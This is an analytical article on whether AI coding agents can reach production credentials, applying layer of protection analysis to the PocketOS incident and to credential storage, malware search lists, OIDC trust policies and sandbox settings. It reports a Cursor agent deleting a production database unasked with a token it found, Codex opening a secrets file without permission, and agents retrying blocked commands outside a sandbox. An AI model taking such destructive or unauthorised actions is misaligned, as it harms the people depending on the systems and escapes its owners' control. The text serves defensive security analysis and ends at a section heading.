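# How Often AI Agents Can Reach Production Credentials from the Machines They Run On

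## What it means for an agent to reach a production credential

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs commands on a computer and reads the output, repeating these steps until it finishes a task. Such agents work on developers' laptops, build servers and cloud machines, which often hold credentials, also called secrets. These are the keys, tokens and passwords that let whoever has them act on a system. A production credential lets its holder read or change a live system that users depend on, such as a shop's order database. If an agent can get at one, a mistake in a minor task can damage the live system, whereas without one the same mistake usually affects only a test copy.

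### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms, lost its production database to a mistake of this kind on 24 April 2026. The next day, its founder, Crane, gave the following sequence of events in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

An agent in the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the copy of a system on which developers try out changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it set out to clear the error by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token for Railway's programming interface (API) to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS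 had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token permitted every operation in the API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and within nine seconds the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is an after-the-fact reconstruction and weak evidence of what led to the command, though such a guess would fit the events.

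Railway disputes parts of this account. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, listed tokens limited to a single workspace or to a single project and environment, and blamed a set-up page that did not make the right choice obvious. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because these tokens limit where the holder can act, while PocketOS wanted to limit which kinds of operation the holder can perform. Abdelwahab also wrote that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies offsite. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quoted Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of hearing about the loss. Before the data came back, the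 rental firms had gone through a Saturday with customers at the counter and three months of bookings missing.

Neither side disputes the part that concerns credentials: a token with full rights lay in a file, and the agent could read it.

### Whose rights an agent has

What an agent can reach depends on its execution environment, which is the machine, container or session where its commands run, together with everything those commands can read or call. Three kinds of execution environment matter most.

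A developer machine is a laptop or workstation that one person uses for many projects. Credentials accumulate there over the years in configuration files, command-line tool sign-ins and forgotten test scripts.

A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine, often a temporary one, that builds, tests and deploys code automatically, with no person sitting at it. When the CI service starts a job, it gives the job the secrets that the job's owner has listed for it. A job that only runs tests may need none, but one that deploys to production must hold a credential that production accepts.

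A cloud shell is a command line that a cloud provider opens in the browser, already signed in as the user. Commands typed there run with the user's full rights in the cloud account, even if the shell contains no key file.

In all three, a command that an agent runs normally has the rights of the user or job that started the agent, because operating systems attach rights to accounts. When a developer starts an agent, the agent and every command it starts run under the developer's account. They can open the files that the developer can open, and each receives a copy of the environment variables, the named settings in which many programs expect to find their passwords. The operating system treats a command the same way whether a person typed it or a model wrote it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API likewise treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a CI job.

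Owners can limit the access an agent inherits by running it in a container that exposes only chosen folders and variables, or under a separate account with few rights. Requiring a person to approve each command leaves the agent's rights unchanged but lets that person block a command.

An agent can also use a credential without seeing it. Developers who log in to servers often use a key agent, a small background program, unrelated to AI, that holds private keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs under the same account. A coding agent that requests a signature from it can open a session on a production server without reading the key, unless the owner has set the key agent to require confirmation each time. Similarly, once a developer signs in to a command-line tool, any command that calls the tool acts as the developer. Many of these tools keep their token in an ordinary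 file or print it on request, so the agent may be able to read it too. A credential broker keeps the credential hidden from the agent by holding it in a separate program that adds it to approved requests.

Whether an agent can read a credential or only have it used on its behalf matters most for theft. A credential the agent can read may end up in a log, a chat transcript or a stranger's hands, and may work from another machine weeks later, while one that is only used on the agent's behalf stays where it is. The distinction makes no difference for an accident like the one at PocketOS, because one authenticated request was enough to cause it.

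### Reach as a chain of conditions

An agent reaches a credential, then, if it can read it or have it used on its behalf with the rights it already has. Whether that opens the way to a particular harm depends on five conditions, all of which must hold for the same credential at the same moment:

1. The credential is present. It lies in the execution environment, or a program that the agent can call holds it.
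2. It is readable or usable with the agent's rights.
3. It is live, so the service still accepts it.
4. It is valid for production, and not just for a test system.
5. It permits the harmful act. The act falls within its scope, the set of actions and resources that the credential allows.

The PocketOS token met all five conditions. If someone had revoked it the week before, it would have failed the third, and the agent would have received an error message. Whether a token meets the fifth condition depends on the harm in question. For example, a token that can only read customer records is enough to leak a database but not to delete one.

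The probability of the whole chain is the probability that a credential is present, times the probability that the agent can use it given that it is present, times the probability that it is live given both, and so on. Multiplying separate averages would mislead, because the conditions tend to occur together. A key that someone uses to deploy every day is likely to be present, live and broad in scope, while a key from an abandoned project may be present long after it stopped working.

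Most machines hold more than one credential, so the chance that at least one works can be higher than the chance for any single credential. Suppose a machine has five production credentials, each with a 10% chance of meeting all the conditions. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one credential meets them is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five work or fail together, for example because one sign-in governs them all, the chance is 10%. It cannot exceed 50%, however the credentials are related. Estimating the share of machines with at least one working credential therefore requires knowing how working credentials cluster on machines, as well as what share of credentials work.

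Credentials also differ in lifetime. A long-lived credential works for months or years, or until someone revokes it, while a short-lived one expires on its own, usually within minutes or hours. The probability that an agent reaches a long-lived production credential should therefore be kept separate from the probability that it reaches any live production credential. If the first counts only credentials that are still live, it cannot exceed the second and can be much lower.

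With keyless authentication (OIDC), for example, a CI job proves its identity with a signed statement and receives a short-lived credential, so no permanent key sits on the runner. For that runner, the first probability falls close to zero. The second may hardly move, because a job still needs a live credential while it deploys, and an agent inside the job is running at the same time. Abdelwahab describes a similar arrangement in Railway's newer connection for AI tools. The user signs in through the browser and chooses which projects to open, and the tool uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. A thief who copied the disk a week later would find no token there, but an agent at work could still change the projects the user had opened.

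Many signed-in tools use a short-lived token for each request and keep a second, long-lived token to fetch replacements. If the agent can read the second token or get a tool to use it, that counts as reaching a long-lived credential, no matter how soon the first token expires.

### Layer of protection analysis

Being able to reach a production credential makes harm possible but does not cause it. Chemical engineers account for conditions like this in layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often one particular cause leads to one particular accident. Several companies developed versions of it in the 1990s, and a textbook followed in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) write that engineers have probably performed several million of these analyses since then. Bridges and Dowell, the textbook's principal authors, say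 the result is only an order-of-magnitude approximation, even when the analyst follows the rules.

In its full form the calculation is a single multiplication:

**accident frequency = initiating event frequency × enabling conditions × each safeguard's probability of failure × conditional modifiers**

The initiating event is the error or failure that starts a possible accident, and its frequency is measured per year. Every later factor is a probability, so multiplying by it either lowers the result or leaves it unchanged. An enabling condition is a state that must hold for the initiating event to lead to harm, but is itself neither a failure nor a safeguard. A conditional modifier is a probability that applies after the loss event, such as the chance that the loss causes a given level of damage.

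If a chemical reactor's cooling fails once in ten years, and the reaction can run away only during a critical phase that takes up 20% of the year, there are 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 dangerous events a year before any safeguards. An automatic shutdown that fails one time in ten reduces this to 0.002. If half of all runaways would do serious damage, the frequency of serious damage is 0.001 a year. These numbers are illustrative, but the 20% is realistic. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) discusses an eight-hour batch reaction that is dangerous for only two of the eight hours. A plant that ran 876 such batches a year would spend 1,752 hours in the critical phase, or 20% of the year's 8,760 hours.

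They use the example to warn against this calculation. Multiplying by 0.2 assumes that a cooling failure outside the critical phase does no harm because someone notices and repairs it. If a valve sticks during a safe hour and nobody notices, the failure is still there when the critical phase begins, and the reaction runs away. In the worst case, every failure leads to a dangerous event, so the factor of 0.2 no longer applies and the estimate returns to 0.1 a year, five times the first answer. To use the lower number, a plant has to confirm that the cooling works before each critical phase.

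The method also requires protection layers to be independent of one another and of the initiating event (*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, 2025). Otherwise the product is too small. In the PocketOS case, Crane counted two safeguards that failed at the same time, Cursor's built-in instructions against destructive commands and the project's own written rules. Both were text for the same model to follow. Bridges and colleagues forbid analysts to count one work crew twice in a scenario, and by that standard the two sets of rules make one safeguard at most. Even counting them as one is generous, because the initiating event was an error by the model that was supposed to obey them.

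A delay on deletions would have qualified more easily, because it works regardless of what the model does. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API call the agent used had no delay until Railway added one after the incident.

### Why reach is an enabling condition

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) sorts the factors by their place in the sequence. Enabling conditions come before the release of hazardous material or energy, and conditional modifiers generally come after it. For an agent, the equivalent of the release is the moment the harmful act affects the production system.

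An agent's ability to reach a production credential is an enabling condition, which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines as a state that neither starts an accident nor guards against it but must be present for it to happen. The token at PocketOS did no damage while it lay in its file. The initiating event, which AIChE defines as the smallest combination of failures or errors that starts an incident sequence, was the agent's unrequested attempt to delete a volume. The token did not guard against that attempt, but the attempt would have failed without a credential that permitted the deletion.

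The formula should multiply the frequency of a particular error by the probability that the agent can reach a production credential when it makes that error. This probability can differ from the average over all machines at all times. Agents that handle deployments have more occasions to issue a destructive command than agents that edit documentation, and they are probably also more likely to be able to reach production credentials. If so, an average over both groups would understate the probability of reach when an agent issues a destructive command.

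As with the stuck valve, multiplying by the fraction of time a credential is live understates the danger from a cause that lasts. A stray command is over in a moment and does nothing if no live credential is within reach, but a malicious instruction in a software package can sit on a machine for weeks until a session holds a live credential.

Analysts can also mistakenly count the probability of reach twice. *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, gives the example of a pump that runs four hours a day. If the failure rate comes from records of that same pump, it already reflects the short hours, and the analyst must not reduce it again. Similarly, a count of incidents in which agents damaged production systems includes only cases in which the agent had reach. Multiplying that count by the probability of reach would apply the probability twice.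 It should instead be applied to a count of all the agents' errors, including the many that presumably did no damage.

In the analysis, the extent of the damage comes after the loss event. AIChE lists the probability of financial impact among the conditional modifiers, along with the probabilities of ignition and of injury. Whether an analysis needs such a modifier depends on what it counts as the accident. If the accident is "an agent deletes a production database", the PocketOS accident was complete after nine seconds and no modifier applies. If it is "customers permanently lose their data" or "customers lose a day's work", the analyst also needs the probability that a deletion leads to that outcome. At PocketOS, customers lost a day's work but did not permanently lose their data. A company that maintains and tests its offsite backups could reasonably count them as a safeguard with a probability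 of failure. It should then leave them out of the modifier, which would cover circumstances such as how much data the deleted volume held and how badly customers needed it that day.

Reach includes whether a credential permits the deletion at all. The credential's scope also affects how much is lost, depending on whether it covers one project or the whole account. Narrower permissions may therefore reduce both reach and loss.

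Bridges and colleagues, who invented LOPA, advise against using enabling conditions and conditional modifiers in general, because companies neither test them regularly nor notice when they change. In about 200 scenarios at one large client, they found that analysts had misused the time-at-risk factor in essentially every case where it appeared, and two common conditional modifiers about 90% of the time. In their experience, the companies that rely most on such factors are those that have set themselves risk targets too strict to meet any other way.

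The objection has force for reach, since a developer can change it at any time by signing in to a new tool. But reach is easier to check than most of the factors the critics complain about. An owner can search an execution environment for credentials, test which ones a service still accepts, and repeat this after every change, whereas nobody can test in advance whether a gas cloud will ignite. The point about precision also helps set the standard of evidence. If any factor in such a calculation is uncertain by about ten times in either direction, the difference between a reach of 60% and 80% hardly matters compared with the difference between values near 1 and near 0.01. Where a production key is always in the agent's home folder, reach is 1 and the factor drops out of the calculation, just as Primatech assigns a probability of 1 to a safety system that operators have permanently bypassed.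 The number to use is in dispute for environments that nobody has searched.

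## Whether to assume that agents have reach or to measure it

An analyst who has not searched an environment still needs a value for reach, and two ways of choosing it are defensible. The analyst can enter 1, which assumes that every agent on a working machine can reach some production credential. Or the analyst can search a sample of machines, test the credentials found, and enter the fraction of machines on which at least one worked. The LOPA formula multiplies its factors, so entering 1 when the true value is 0.01 overstates the accident frequency a hundredfold, and the reverse error understates it by the same factor.

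### The case for assuming reach

A coding agent normally inherits its user's rights, as *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) also notes, and the limits that vendors supply are loose by default. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces around the shell commands the agent runs, but it is off until the user turns it on. Even then, according to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. The sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file reader follows separate permission rules, so it may still be able to open a key file that the sandbox hides from shell commands. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns that the program, as installed, can reach authentication keys.

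Add-ons inherit the agent's access rights. A skill, for example, is a package of instructions and scripts for a particular task, and many agent frameworks run skills directly on the user's machine. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls this ambient authority, meaning that an installed skill can use whatever the agent's process can, including cloud credential files, without anyone granting it a particular credential.

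Hiding credentials is hard even for someone who sets out to do it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 design decisions for the program that surrounds a model and runs its commands. One rule is that the program should hide from every tool, in every mode, the fixed places where logins are stored, but Joshi's own program broke this rule.

An agent can also come across a credential during ordinary work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects user reports, including one in which OpenAI's coding agent Codex opened a file of project secrets without permission while exploring a project to fix a test. One report isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but the agent opened the file without a malicious instruction.

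### Where credentials lie

Anyone can predict most of the places. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, has mapped them for developers' machines. The main types are these:

| Type | Typical location | What lies there | How long it tends to last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shell history | `.bash_history`, `.zsh_history` | Keys and database passwords that someone once pasted into a command | The file keeps them indefinitely |
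| Environment files | `.env`, `.env.local`, shell profiles | A project's keys, often copied from an earlier project | Developers rarely change them |
| Cloud credential files | `~/.aws`, `~/.config/gcloud`, `~/.azure` | Whatever the cloud tool saved at sign-in | Hours for session tokens, no expiry for static keys |
| SSH keys | `~/.ssh` | Private keys for logging in to servers, often with no passphrase | Years |
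| Package tokens | `.npmrc`, `.pypirc`, `~/.docker/config.json` | Tokens for publishing and downloading software packages | Often left in place after the work is done |
| Agent logs and configuration | `.claude`, `.cursor`, temporary folders | Credentials that an agent created or handled, and those for its connected tools | Copies outlive the task |

Someone with a cloud key can often change a live system directly, while someone with a package token can do so indirectly, by publishing a bad version of a package that the system later installs. Environment files are hard to protect because they sit in the folder where the agent works. Joshi notes that hiding them prevents some ordinary work, while leaving them readable exposes them to an agent steered by injected text.

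Credential-stealing malware depends on the same predictability. Mini Shai-Hulud, a malware family aimed at developers' machines and CI runners, searches a fixed list of locations. GitGuardian (2026) counted 189 locations in the version that the malware's makers published in May 2026 and 469 in a version that appeared that August. The Linux list grew from 89 to 290, the macOS list from 88 to 129 and the Windows list from 12 to 50. The additions included the files of several coding agents, such as Cursor and Codex.

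The count measures how widely attackers search, but it is weak evidence of how often they find something. No machine has all 469 places, since the total covers three operating systems. Some of the additions are cryptocurrency wallets, and on Linux the new version also searches other users' files, which an agent with ordinary rights usually cannot open. Still, the list is good evidence that a program can search likely places without any prior information about the machine it is on.

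### The chance that at least one credential works

An agent needs only one working credential. Let *p* be the probability that a single credential on a machine is usable, meaning that it meets all five conditions for the harm in question. The credential fails with probability 1 − *p*. If credentials fail independently of one another, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the probability that at least one works is

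**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

*GitGuardian launches endpoint protection for laptops* (Salivio, 2026) reported an average of 150 credentials per developer laptop in a GitGuardian trial. With *n* = 150, the formula gives about a 14% chance that at least one credential is usable if one in a thousand is, and 78% if one in a hundred is.

| Credentials on the machine | *p* = 0.0001 | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
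| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% | nearly 100% |

While *n* times *p* is well below 1, the chance of reach is close to that product, so ten times as many usable credentials means about ten times the reach. Beyond that, reach grows more slowly. With 150 credentials, it passes 50% when about one in 217 is usable and 95% when about one in 50 is. This is the strongest argument for assuming reach, because someone who thinks that 99% of the 150 credentials on a laptop are useless should still expect reach on nearly four laptops in five, if the credentials fail independently.

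Hardly anyone has published a value for *p*. Salivio reported that one laptop at a large European telecoms company held about 2,000 credentials, seven of which were still valid against production systems. That makes *p* 0.0035, which would give a reach of 41% on a laptop with 150 credentials, but one laptop that a vendor chose to publicise is a poor basis for an average. The formula was hardly needed for that laptop, since an agent had reach if it could use any of the seven credentials for the harmful act.

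The formula's assumption of independence is weak because credentials cluster on some machines. Suppose ten laptops average 150 credentials because nine hold 20 each and one holds 1,320. At *p* = 0.01, each of the nine has an 18% chance of holding a usable credential, and the tenth is almost certain to hold one. The expected share of laptops with reach is then about 26%, but applying the formula to the average gives 78%. Real counts are uneven too. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 44% of the machines that an earlier malware campaign had compromised held more than ten credentials, and only 5% held more than 100.

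Copies have a similar effect. If the 150 credentials on a laptop are 50 keys with three copies each, all three copies of a key stop working at the same time, and the estimate falls from 78% to about 40%. Usable credentials may also be concentrated among a few people. If only the 10% of developers who deploy to production have any, agents can reach usable credentials on at most 10% of laptops, however many keys that no longer work are on the rest.

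Clustering can also make the true figure higher than the formula predicts. A developer who replaces a production key whenever it expires, and never deletes the old copies, always has one usable key among many expired ones. If every laptop held exactly one usable credential among its 150, the formula would give 63%, but the true figure would be 100%.

### The case for measuring

Most of the credentials that scanners find could not harm a live system. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 (about 9%) were valid, and many of the valid ones could do little damage. According to GitGuardian's breakdown, 34% were keys for three web-search and scraping services, which mainly let a thief run searches at the owner's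 expense. Another 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, some of them presumably for test copies.

Someone who assumes reach can calculate it from these figures. If only the database strings matter and all of them open production databases, *p* is 14% of 9%, or about 1.2%, and a laptop with 150 such credentials has a reach of about 84%. If only one string in ten opens a production database, reach drops to about 17%. The survey doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Owners have more reason to revoke a key they published by mistake than one that has never left their laptop, so the share of valid keys may be higher on laptops than among published keys.

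The better argument for measuring reach is that environments differ. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI makes a user's configured secrets available during container setup and removes them before the agent starts work. An agent there can find a production key only if someone has left one elsewhere, such as in the project's files. For another arrangement, OpenAI advises keeping outside credentials out of the environment altogether. Code that the agent writes can still read one live key, but the only action that key authorises in OpenAI's API is connecting environments. Assigning every environment a reach of 1 would treat both arrangements the same as a laptop with an administrator's cloud key in the home folder.

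Assuming that reach is always 1, instead of measuring it, can lead companies to spend money on the wrong fix. Suppose two teams each have agents that attempt a total of ten destructive operations a year. One team runs its agents on laptops, where reach is 0.8, and the other in containers, where it is 0.01. The laptop team should expect eight attempts a year in which an agent can reach a usable credential, and the container team one every ten years. If both teams assumed a reach of 1, they would each expect ten a year. The laptop team would then see no benefit in moving to containers and would choose to halve its agents' errors instead. That would leave it with four such attempts a year, while moving would leave it with one every ten years.

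But in LOPA, a control that keeps credentials away from the agent can count as a protection layer, provided its owner tests and audits it and prevents unauthorised changes to it. Bridges and colleagues prefer this kind of credit because it can be proved in the field. The container team would get its lower number from a control it maintains, and reach itself would stay at 1.

Not every sandbox would pass the test of independence in layer of protection analysis (LOPA). When a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, the model can by default retry it outside, and in the most permissive mode no one has to approve the retry. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Owners can change both settings, but until they do, the sandbox fails the test because it depends partly on the model whose errors it is meant to contain.

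### What process engineers require for a value below one

Chemical engineers have long had the same argument about enabling conditions and conditional modifiers. Chastain wrote in *Use and Misuse of Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* that they were among the most contentious factors in layer of protection analysis (LOPA) and could either make an estimate more accurate or cause gross errors. When AIChE's process-safety centre considered a book on them around 2010, Bridges and Dowell advised against it. The book went ahead because many members of the steering committee already used the factors and wanted guidance. Bridges joined the writing committee mainly to add warnings.

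*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) provides independent evidence of misuse in the United Kingdom. It examined 15 analyses that fuel-storage companies submitted to the safety regulator after an explosion at the Buncefield depot. The reviewers found that the companies had not justified their conditional modifiers and tended to set them lower than expected. Several analyses counted low staffing more than once, first to argue that nobody would be near the tank and then to argue that nobody would die. One company multiplied by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, cutting its estimate tenfold. The reviewers suggested removing both factors.

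The reviewers' data also show how much freedom the analysts had. One analysis listed a probability of 10, although a probability cannot exceed 1. In the other 14, the product of all the modifiers ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.07, a factor of roughly 170, for the same type of accident. Some of this variation may reflect real differences between sites, but only one of the 15 analyses included a test of how much its answer depended on an assumption. Conditional modifiers are only an analogy for reach, but a fairly close one, since both are probabilities that lower the estimate and that companies seldom check.

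Some papers defend using these factors. Primatech's *Addressing Enablers in LOPA* argues that leaving out enabling conditions can make results overly conservative and that including them takes little extra work. *Don't be Afraid of Conditional Modifiers* recommends "a healthy respect" for the modifiers because misusing them is dangerous. AIChE's *When AND When NOT to Use Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers* warns that entering 1 for a conditional modifier whose true value is much smaller can direct money to the wrong risks, and that the distortion grows when an analysis contains several such factors.

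The two camps largely agree that an analyst who uses a probability below 1 must justify it. AIChE tells analysts to avoid using an enabling condition when they lack the data to assign it a probability, or when the company cannot keep the value valid over time. Primatech requires process data or expert opinion behind every value and forbids lowering one merely to meet a risk target. Omitting a factor has the same effect as setting it to 1, so an analyst who follows these rules enters 1 for an environment that nobody has searched.

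They also agree that small reductions are not worth claiming. Primatech allows analysts to treat a probability of 0.5 or more as 1 and generally uses such factors only when they are 0.1 or lower. AIChE notes that some companies require a full tenfold reduction. Bridges and colleagues, when estimating the probability that a person is in the danger zone, round anything above 0.3 up to 1, because 0.3 is about halfway between 0.1 and 1 on a logarithmic scale. Under these conventions, a measured reach of 0.6 would leave the result unchanged, while a reach of 0.05 would divide it by 20.

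Even a well-measured value can mislead if the credential also affects a safeguard. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) showed that LOPA's assumption of independence fails when a plant's control and safety systems share a communication link, because an intruder in one can cross to the other. A credential with broad permissions can create the same dependence. Suppose the probability of reach is 0.05 and the probability that backups fail is 0.1. Multiplying them gives 0.005, but if the same key can delete both the database and the backups, and the agent's command does so, the correct figure is 0.05.

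### Measurements that would decide between them

The share of credentials that work does not determine the share of machines with reach, so researchers would need to count environments. For each environment, they would record whether the agent could use at least one production credential to cause a stated harm, and whether any such credential was long-lived. They would report laptops, CI runners, cloud shells and containers separately. A constant of 1 would be right for any kind of environment where nearly every instance had reach, but no single constant would fit all kinds if the share with reach were near 1 for some and below 0.1 for others.

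The search has to run with the agent's own permissions. A command that a user types into Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, so checking by hand may not show what the agent can reach. Joshi suggests trying hidden paths, in several spellings, through every tool the agent has, and planting a dummy variable with a secret-like name to see whether the agent's commands can read it. Add-ons need the same check because many run outside the sandbox. Key agents and signed-in tools can use a credential without revealing it, so the test for them is a harmless request that requires authentication.

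Some credentials will be hard to test because passwords and private keys often don't show which service accepts them. GitGuardian reports that 46% of critical leaked secrets have no automatic validity check. Researchers could report a range, with a lower figure that counts only confirmed credentials and an upper figure that treats every unchecked one as usable. An upper figure below 0.1 would justify using a lower value in the calculation, while entering 1 would be justified if the lower figure were above 0.5. For results in between, researchers would have to ask the machines' owners what the unidentified credentials give access to.

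The sample should be random. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* cautions against treating the average of 150 credentials as an estimate for developer machines in general. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) adds that a vendor's count depends on what its detector covers, how it defines a secret and how it handles duplicates. A fairly small sample can be enough. If none of 29 randomly chosen machines has a usable production credential, reach in the group they were drawn from is below 0.1 with 95% confidence, provided the search misses nothing. Showing that it is below 0.01 takes 299 machines with the same result.

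Researchers would also have to scan the same machines repeatedly, because signing in to a new tool can leave a usable production credential on a machine that had none. Suppose 5% of the machines without such a credential gain one each week and nobody removes any. A group of machines that started with none would have a reach of about 10% after two weeks and 49% after 13. At that rate, a company that scanned once a quarter could not claim a reach of 10%.

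## Whether to give agents safer credentials or none at all

An owner who finds that agents can reach production credentials has two main ways to make this less likely. Cloud providers and identity firms favor replacing permanent keys with temporary credentials that permit only what a task needs. Other engineers, some at the same companies, think an agent should hold no credentials at all, because anyone who can get it to read their text may be able to steer it. They would have a credential broker make authenticated requests for the agent.

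Both proposals respond to the same faults. From five incidents in 2025 and 2026, *Agent Authenticator* derived four classes of failure:

1. Ambient bearer secrets: the agent, the commands it starts and other code on the machine can all read the credential, which then works from anywhere.
2. In-agent controls: the safeguards run inside the process they are meant to restrain, so text that subverts the agent can subvert them too.
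3. Over-broad scope: the credential permits far more than the task requires and lasts far longer.
4. Missing attribution: services cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, and nothing ties an action to the person who authorised it.

The PocketOS deletion involved all four.

### How keyless authentication works

When a CI job on GitHub deploys to Amazon's cloud, AWS, keyless authentication runs as follows:

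1. The owner creates a role in the cloud account, which is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a limited time. A role in AWS has two policies. The trust policy specifies who may take on the role, and the permissions policy specifies what they may then do.
2. The running job requests an identity token from GitHub. This is a signed statement about the job, including its repository, its branch and the account that started it. The example token in GitHub's *OpenID Connect* expires five minutes after GitHub issues it.
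3. The job sends the token to AWS, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the statement with the trust policy. It checks the issuer (the service that signed the token), the audience (the recipient the token is meant for) and the subject, which combines the repository with a branch, tag or environment.
4. If everything matches, AWS returns a temporary credential for the role. According to AWS, it lasts an hour by default. The job can ask for as little as 15 minutes or as much as the role's maximum, which the owner sets at between one and 12 hours.
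5. The job signs its requests with this credential, and AWS checks each request against the permissions policy.

On AWS, a job's cloud credential expires after a set time, although GitHub describes it as lasting only as long as the job. If a job finishes in ten minutes, a copy of its one-hour credential can work elsewhere for up to another 50 minutes.

Short-lived credentials also do little to restrict a program that can request new ones. In tests reported in Datadog Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023), researchers kept one GitHub job idle for up to six hours and used it to fetch a new identity token whenever the old one expired. An agent running in a job that has permission to request tokens can do the same.

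### What a loose trust policy lets in

By default, identity tokens for all GitHub customers carry the same issuer. A trust policy that checks only the issuer therefore establishes that a job ran on GitHub, but not whose job it was. The condition on the subject determines which jobs qualify:

| Condition on the subject | Jobs that can take on the role |
| --- | --- |
| None | Any job in any repository on GitHub, including a stranger's |
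| `repo:octo-org/*` | Any job in any of the organisation's repositories |
| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:*` | Any job in one repository, on any branch |
| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch that name no environment |
| `repo:octo-org/octo-repo:environment:Production` | Jobs that name the Production environment, whatever their branch |

GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that when a job names an environment, its subject contains the environment instead of the branch. An owner who wants to check more can customise the subject, and since February 2026 AWS (2026) has also accepted conditions on some of GitHub's other claims. If an organisation gives up its name and a stranger registers it, the stranger's jobs could match the old policy. For repositories created after 15 July 2026, GitHub prevents this by adding permanent ID numbers to the subject.

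Some AWS accounts have loose policies. Datadog Security Labs collected the names of more than 500 roles in over 275 AWS accounts from public workflow files, then tried to assume each role from an unrelated repository. AWS gave them credentials for some of the roles, but Datadog did not publish how many.

One role belonged to the UK's Government Digital Service. Its trust policy seemed to require the right repository and branch, but the configuration contained two blocks with the same name. Terraform, the tool that processed it, dropped the block with that requirement and kept only the second, which checked the audience. Anyone on GitHub could therefore have read and changed every private repository the agency kept in AWS's code-hosting service. The agency said these were backup copies, found no sign of misuse and fixed the policy within 26 hours of the report.

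Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create a role that trusts GitHub without a condition on the subject. It does not check existing policies until someone edits them, according to its *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*. An organisation-wide condition can satisfy the requirement, but BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification* warns that it lets any member who can write to one of the organisation's repositories run a workflow that takes on the role.

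A search for cloud keys on a laptop can miss an agent's access to production. The agent usually has its user's write access to GitHub. If that access extends to workflow files, the agent could push one that takes on the production role, even with no cloud key on the laptop.

Attackers took a similar route in a 2025 breach described in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). An infected software package stole a developer's GitHub token. The attackers used it to enter the company's GitHub account, where they extracted a service account's credentials from the CI system. They used those credentials to obtain a temporary AWS credential through the company's legitimate trust policy. The role behind it could create other roles, so they created one with full administrator rights, less than 72 hours after the first theft. They then copied files and terminated production servers and databases.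 Using a temporary credential did not prevent this, because the role permitted too much.

### Scope by action, resource and environment

A permissions policy limits which actions a credential can perform and on which resources. The British role could read and write to every repository in the account. After Datadog's report, the agency removed the read permission, which a job that only copies code into a backup does not need. The role could still write to every repository.

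Owners usually limit the environment by creating separate roles for staging and production and letting only production jobs take on the production role.

Some permissions let a role bypass its other limits. A role that can create an administrator role effectively has an administrator's rights, even if its policy allows few actions. Google Cloud therefore advises letting a deployment role update existing infrastructure but not create accounts or roles. For riskier changes, it recommends requiring a second person's approval or granting extra rights that expire.

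AWS also lets a program narrow a role's permissions for a single session with a session policy. According to AWS, the session gets only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow. If a role can read and delete files in several storage folders and the session policy allows only reading, the session can read the files in those folders but not delete them.

*Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* (Goodman, 2026), a post for AWS, describes using narrower sessions to control agents more finely. Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, gives each agent one role for everything it does, and an agent can request narrower sessions for particular tools. If the agent requests the session itself and can still use the broader role, the restriction is voluntary and fails LOPA's test of independence. If the program that launches the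 agent requests the session and passes on only the resulting credential, the agent cannot widen that credential's permissions.

Identity firms concentrate on attribution. *Agent Authenticator* lists services that register each agent in a company's directory with a human sponsor, and others that issue each agent a certificate with a named owner. These services make it easier to find out whose agent did something, but do not by themselves prevent the action.

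### The case for holding no credential

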